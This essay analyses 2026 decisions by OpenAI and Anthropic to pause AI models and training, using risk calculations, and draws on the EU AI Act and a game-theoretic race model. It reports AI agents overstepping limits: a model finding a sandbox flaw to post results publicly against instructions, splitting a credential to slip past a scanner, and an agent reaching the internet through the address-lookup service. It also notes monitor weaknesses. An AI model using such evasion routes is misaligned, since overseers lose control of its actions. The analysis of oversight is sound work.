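In 2026, AI companies had to decide whether to stop some of their own most capable models, with no monthly limit in force and no agreed estimate of the danger. OpenAI described its decisions in the most detail. Most of them stopped training, which leaves the models that customers already have in service. (Calculations without a named source are the author's own.)

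### Internal use of a long-running model

OpenAI's clearest pause of a model in use involved one available only to its own staff. The company had built it to work on a single task for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models gave up when they hit a security restriction, but this one often tried to get around it.

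In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public website. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but pausing the model could not undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen the technique. Six later record entries cite it.

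In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together while its program was running.

OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no harm because it timed out. The timeout is a poor reason to call the action minor, although the damage would have been confined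 to that machine.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It did not publish how long the pause lasted, how often the model had misbehaved, or how many hours staff had used it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how reassuring this record is. If serious incidents had been happening once a month on average, there would still be a 25 percent chance of seeing none in six weeks.

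### The training pauses of August

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

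On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

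OpenAI had learned that a failure could do more damage, though it had not measured a higher chance of one. If an operator should stop when the hazard exceeds b/L, where b is the monthly benefit and L is the loss from a failure, then a tenfold increase in L cuts the acceptable hazard to a tenth. Experts who disagree about the hazard can still agree that this threshold has fallen.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for evidence of aligned behaviour in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). By then it had concluded that Astra was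 at the Critical level. It released the model on September 3 with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping individual runs. When its monitors raise the most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is sensible if an unnecessary interruption does far less harm than a missed attack, but the rule works only if the monitors detect the attack. The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that research by Anthropic and others has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

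Days before OpenAI announced its pause, its main rival, Anthropic, said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless paused its higher-risk training environments that summer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign. She argued that the aim should be to give companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

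### An assumption that failed in September

On September 20, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information. The agent had to identify facts about the writer of a blog post using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that when its searches failed, the agent guessed that the task came from a published test and searched the test's questions for the answer. When that failed too, it began testing its network connection and found that the service that looks up website addresses could still reach the internet. It used that service to send questions to another company's chatbot. It asked for the capital of France, and the correct answer showed that the route worked. It then sent 18 more questions.

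The run did not stop automatically, though OpenAI had expected it to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out more simulated attacks on its own systems.

OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Ord and colleagues want risk estimates to allow for this kind of mistake, since a tiny estimate based on that assumption would have been little guide to the actual risk.

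OpenAI permanently stopped training the affected model but only paused the others. That makes sense if the tendency to evade restrictions was a fault of that one model and the network gap was a risk with all of them. But if the tendency came from a training method that several models share, closing the gap removed one opportunity to evade restrictions and left the tendency in place. OpenAI reported that the training rewards had already correctly penalised the behaviour, so it could not simply attribute the behaviour to a faulty reward.

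To test the repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training and internal use on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while hiding from the monitors.

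The public learned of the resumption on October 23. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

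An operator with two such searches could estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, an independent team finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the flaws on the first team's list. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws, there are about 20, of which about 6 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for any team to find.

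### Deciding without a failure rate

| What OpenAI stopped | Use or training | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a long-running model | use | evaded security controls | new safeguards that passed a replay of past incidents | not published |
| Research runs with code or internet tools, July | use in research | the Hugging Face break-in | a check of each kind of work | varied |
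| Astra work with weaker security, August | both | possible Critical capability | stricter security | varied |
| Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | training | the break-in and concerns about Astra | stronger security and monitoring | two weeks |
| The largest planned training run | training | the same | new safety and security requirements in place | until August 28 |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, September | both | an agent reached the internet | a closed gap and more simulated attacks | 11 days |

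OpenAI's accounts of these decisions include some failure rates from tests, but no estimate of the monthly chance of a catastrophe. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that these figures do not describe normal use.

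A perfect score in a test also leaves room for a substantial failure rate. A model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time would pass 100 tests in a row about 5 percent of the time. To get from a test result to a monthly hazard, an operator needs two more numbers:

monthly hazard ≈ tempting situations per month × chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe.

With 1,000 such situations a month, a 0.3 percent chance of an attempt in each, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 0.03 percent a month. Two experts who agree on every test result could still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of how likely an attempt is to end in catastrophe, which no company can test safely.

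A short pause can be worthwhile even if the dispute remains unsettled. In the earlier example, the operator's system earns 1 unit a month and a catastrophe would cost 500. A two-week delay costs about 0.46 units, so it is worthwhile if repairs made during it lower the total chance of a catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points. Over ten years of use, the pessimist puts that chance at 70 percent and the optimist at 1.2 percent, so even the optimist should agree to the delay if the repairs would remove about a thirteenth of the risk.

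The experts' disagreement matters again when safeguards are permanent. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If monitoring reduced the operator's earnings by 0.2 units a month, it would have to lower the hazard by 0.04 percentage points a month to be worthwhile. That is a twenty-fifth of the pessimist's estimate of the hazard. The optimist estimates the whole hazard at only 0.01 percent a month, so even perfect monitoring would cost more than it saved.

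Companies also stopped models at other stages. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 soon after launch, and OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release prevents customers from misusing the model, but it does not reduce the danger inside the company, where the model may still be running. The Hugging Face break-in and the September incident both began in internal testing or training.

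### Scheduled retirements

Companies also retire models when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT because it had a successor to offer.

A retirement like this resembles age replacement, since the company plans the date and replaces the model with the next in a long series. But an operator replaces an ageing machine because its hazard has risen and a new one is safer, while an AI company usually replaces a model because the new one is more capable or cheaper to run, and so earns more.

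Those earnings may not make up for a difference in safety. In the earlier comparison of a model earning 1 unit a month with a successor earning 1.2, switching is a mistake if the successor's hazard is more than 0.04 percentage points a month higher. The operator's two experts disagree by 0.99 points about the hazard of a single system, so a company that switches for commercial reasons may be taking a side in a safety dispute without noticing.

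The safety pauses look even less like age replacement. OpenAI paused models that were new or still in training, while its staff were still discovering their faults. If repairs make such a model safer over time, its hazard is falling, and Denardo and Fox's result rules out replacing it because of its age. It is better to pause the model, look for faults and repair them, as in the pause for a test in the example after the coal plant. Age replacement would be relevant only if a model's hazard rose during service.

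### What the written rules require

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it must also have safeguards that do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. It must pause if those safeguards are missing, which is why Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August slowdown as required by the framework.

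The framework does not state how low a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. This does not solve the earlier problem with self-imposed stopping dates, because the people who promise to stop can also decide that it is not yet time to stop. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it to Astra.

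In February 2026, Anthropic changed its commitment to pause so that it depends on how far ahead of its competitors the company is. A company that is barely ahead, or behind, may reasonably think that pausing alone would achieve little. But if every company adopts the same rule, none of them has to pause in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is probably greatest.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission can also ask for safeguards when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, a standard that can be met without agreement on the probability of harm. A restriction, withdrawal or recall applies to the European market and would not by itself stop a company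 from training or testing the model elsewhere.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI's slow response in September shows why that ability matters, but a company that can stop a model quickly still has to decide when to do it.

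### If a rival keeps running

A common objection to stopping is that a rival will carry on, so the world will be no safer and the rival will get ahead.

Whether a pause in use lowers the total danger depends on where the customers go. Suppose a share d of them switch to a rival's model that is r times as dangerous for the same work. The pause lowers the total danger as long as d × r is less than 1. If half the customers move to a model that is twice as dangerous, the total danger stays the same. The risk of customers switching matters little for the pause of OpenAI's long-running model, which had no outside customers.

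A pause in training gives a rival time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The example uses the 18-month scenario from Gan's earlier paper that ends when AI surpasses top human experts. Both the six-month lead and the time the follower would need to catch up are the AI Futures Project's judgments.

The follower does not catch up in six months when the leader stops, because much of its progress comes from copying. It closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month through ideas that spread from the leader, so this help dwindles as the gap closes, and it has to rely on its own slower research. If u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops,

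time to catch up / original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

When u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead lasts through a twelve-month pause. The long-running model's unauthorised submission led to an example of this kind of copying. One of the later record entries that used its technique came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which credited the source.

Gan then calculates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe.

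| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and the follower races | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |

On these figures, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a mutual pause by stopping alone, so the rival's refusal is a poor reason not to pause. But this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, the follower poses no danger until it reaches the level at which the leader stopped, which takes the whole twelve months. The danger from both countries also ends when one of them reaches the final level, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country reaches the final level itself, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent under the main assumption.

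A monthly risk limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. In Gan's scenario, with the follower racing, such a limit lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one.

OpenAI's pauses were far too short to erase a twelve-month lead. Competing companies may be much closer together than the countries in the model, but a follower that copies nothing and moves at a constant speed would need a month to close a one-month gap, so an 11-day pause would not lose the lead. The two pauses whose length OpenAI published took 25 days altogether, and a company a month ahead would lose its lead if it paused many more times, unless its rivals also paused or its repairs prevented later delays.

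A longer pause therefore needs an agreement, and each side has to be able to catch the other cheating. In the model, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody catches in time at 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is p, and a country that is caught ends up in a race, it has no reason to cheat when

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2,

which means that p must be at least 32 percent. That is enough to remove the incentive, though a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it about two times in three. Gan chose the values for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence supports the most important ones.

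Keeping p at that level becomes harder as the pause goes on. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even while research is paused, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to catch it, and the cost of adequate inspection eventually exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months. The agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, and 31.8 months if inspection costs half as much. If inspection costs twice as much, the countries have no reason to sign.

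The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, much longer than any of these. It would need cheaper inspections or stronger safety commitments, and the inspections would have to become faster over time. At the start of the pause, finding a secret advance ten months after it began would be soon enough, but a year later the same delay would give the follower time to overtake the leader.
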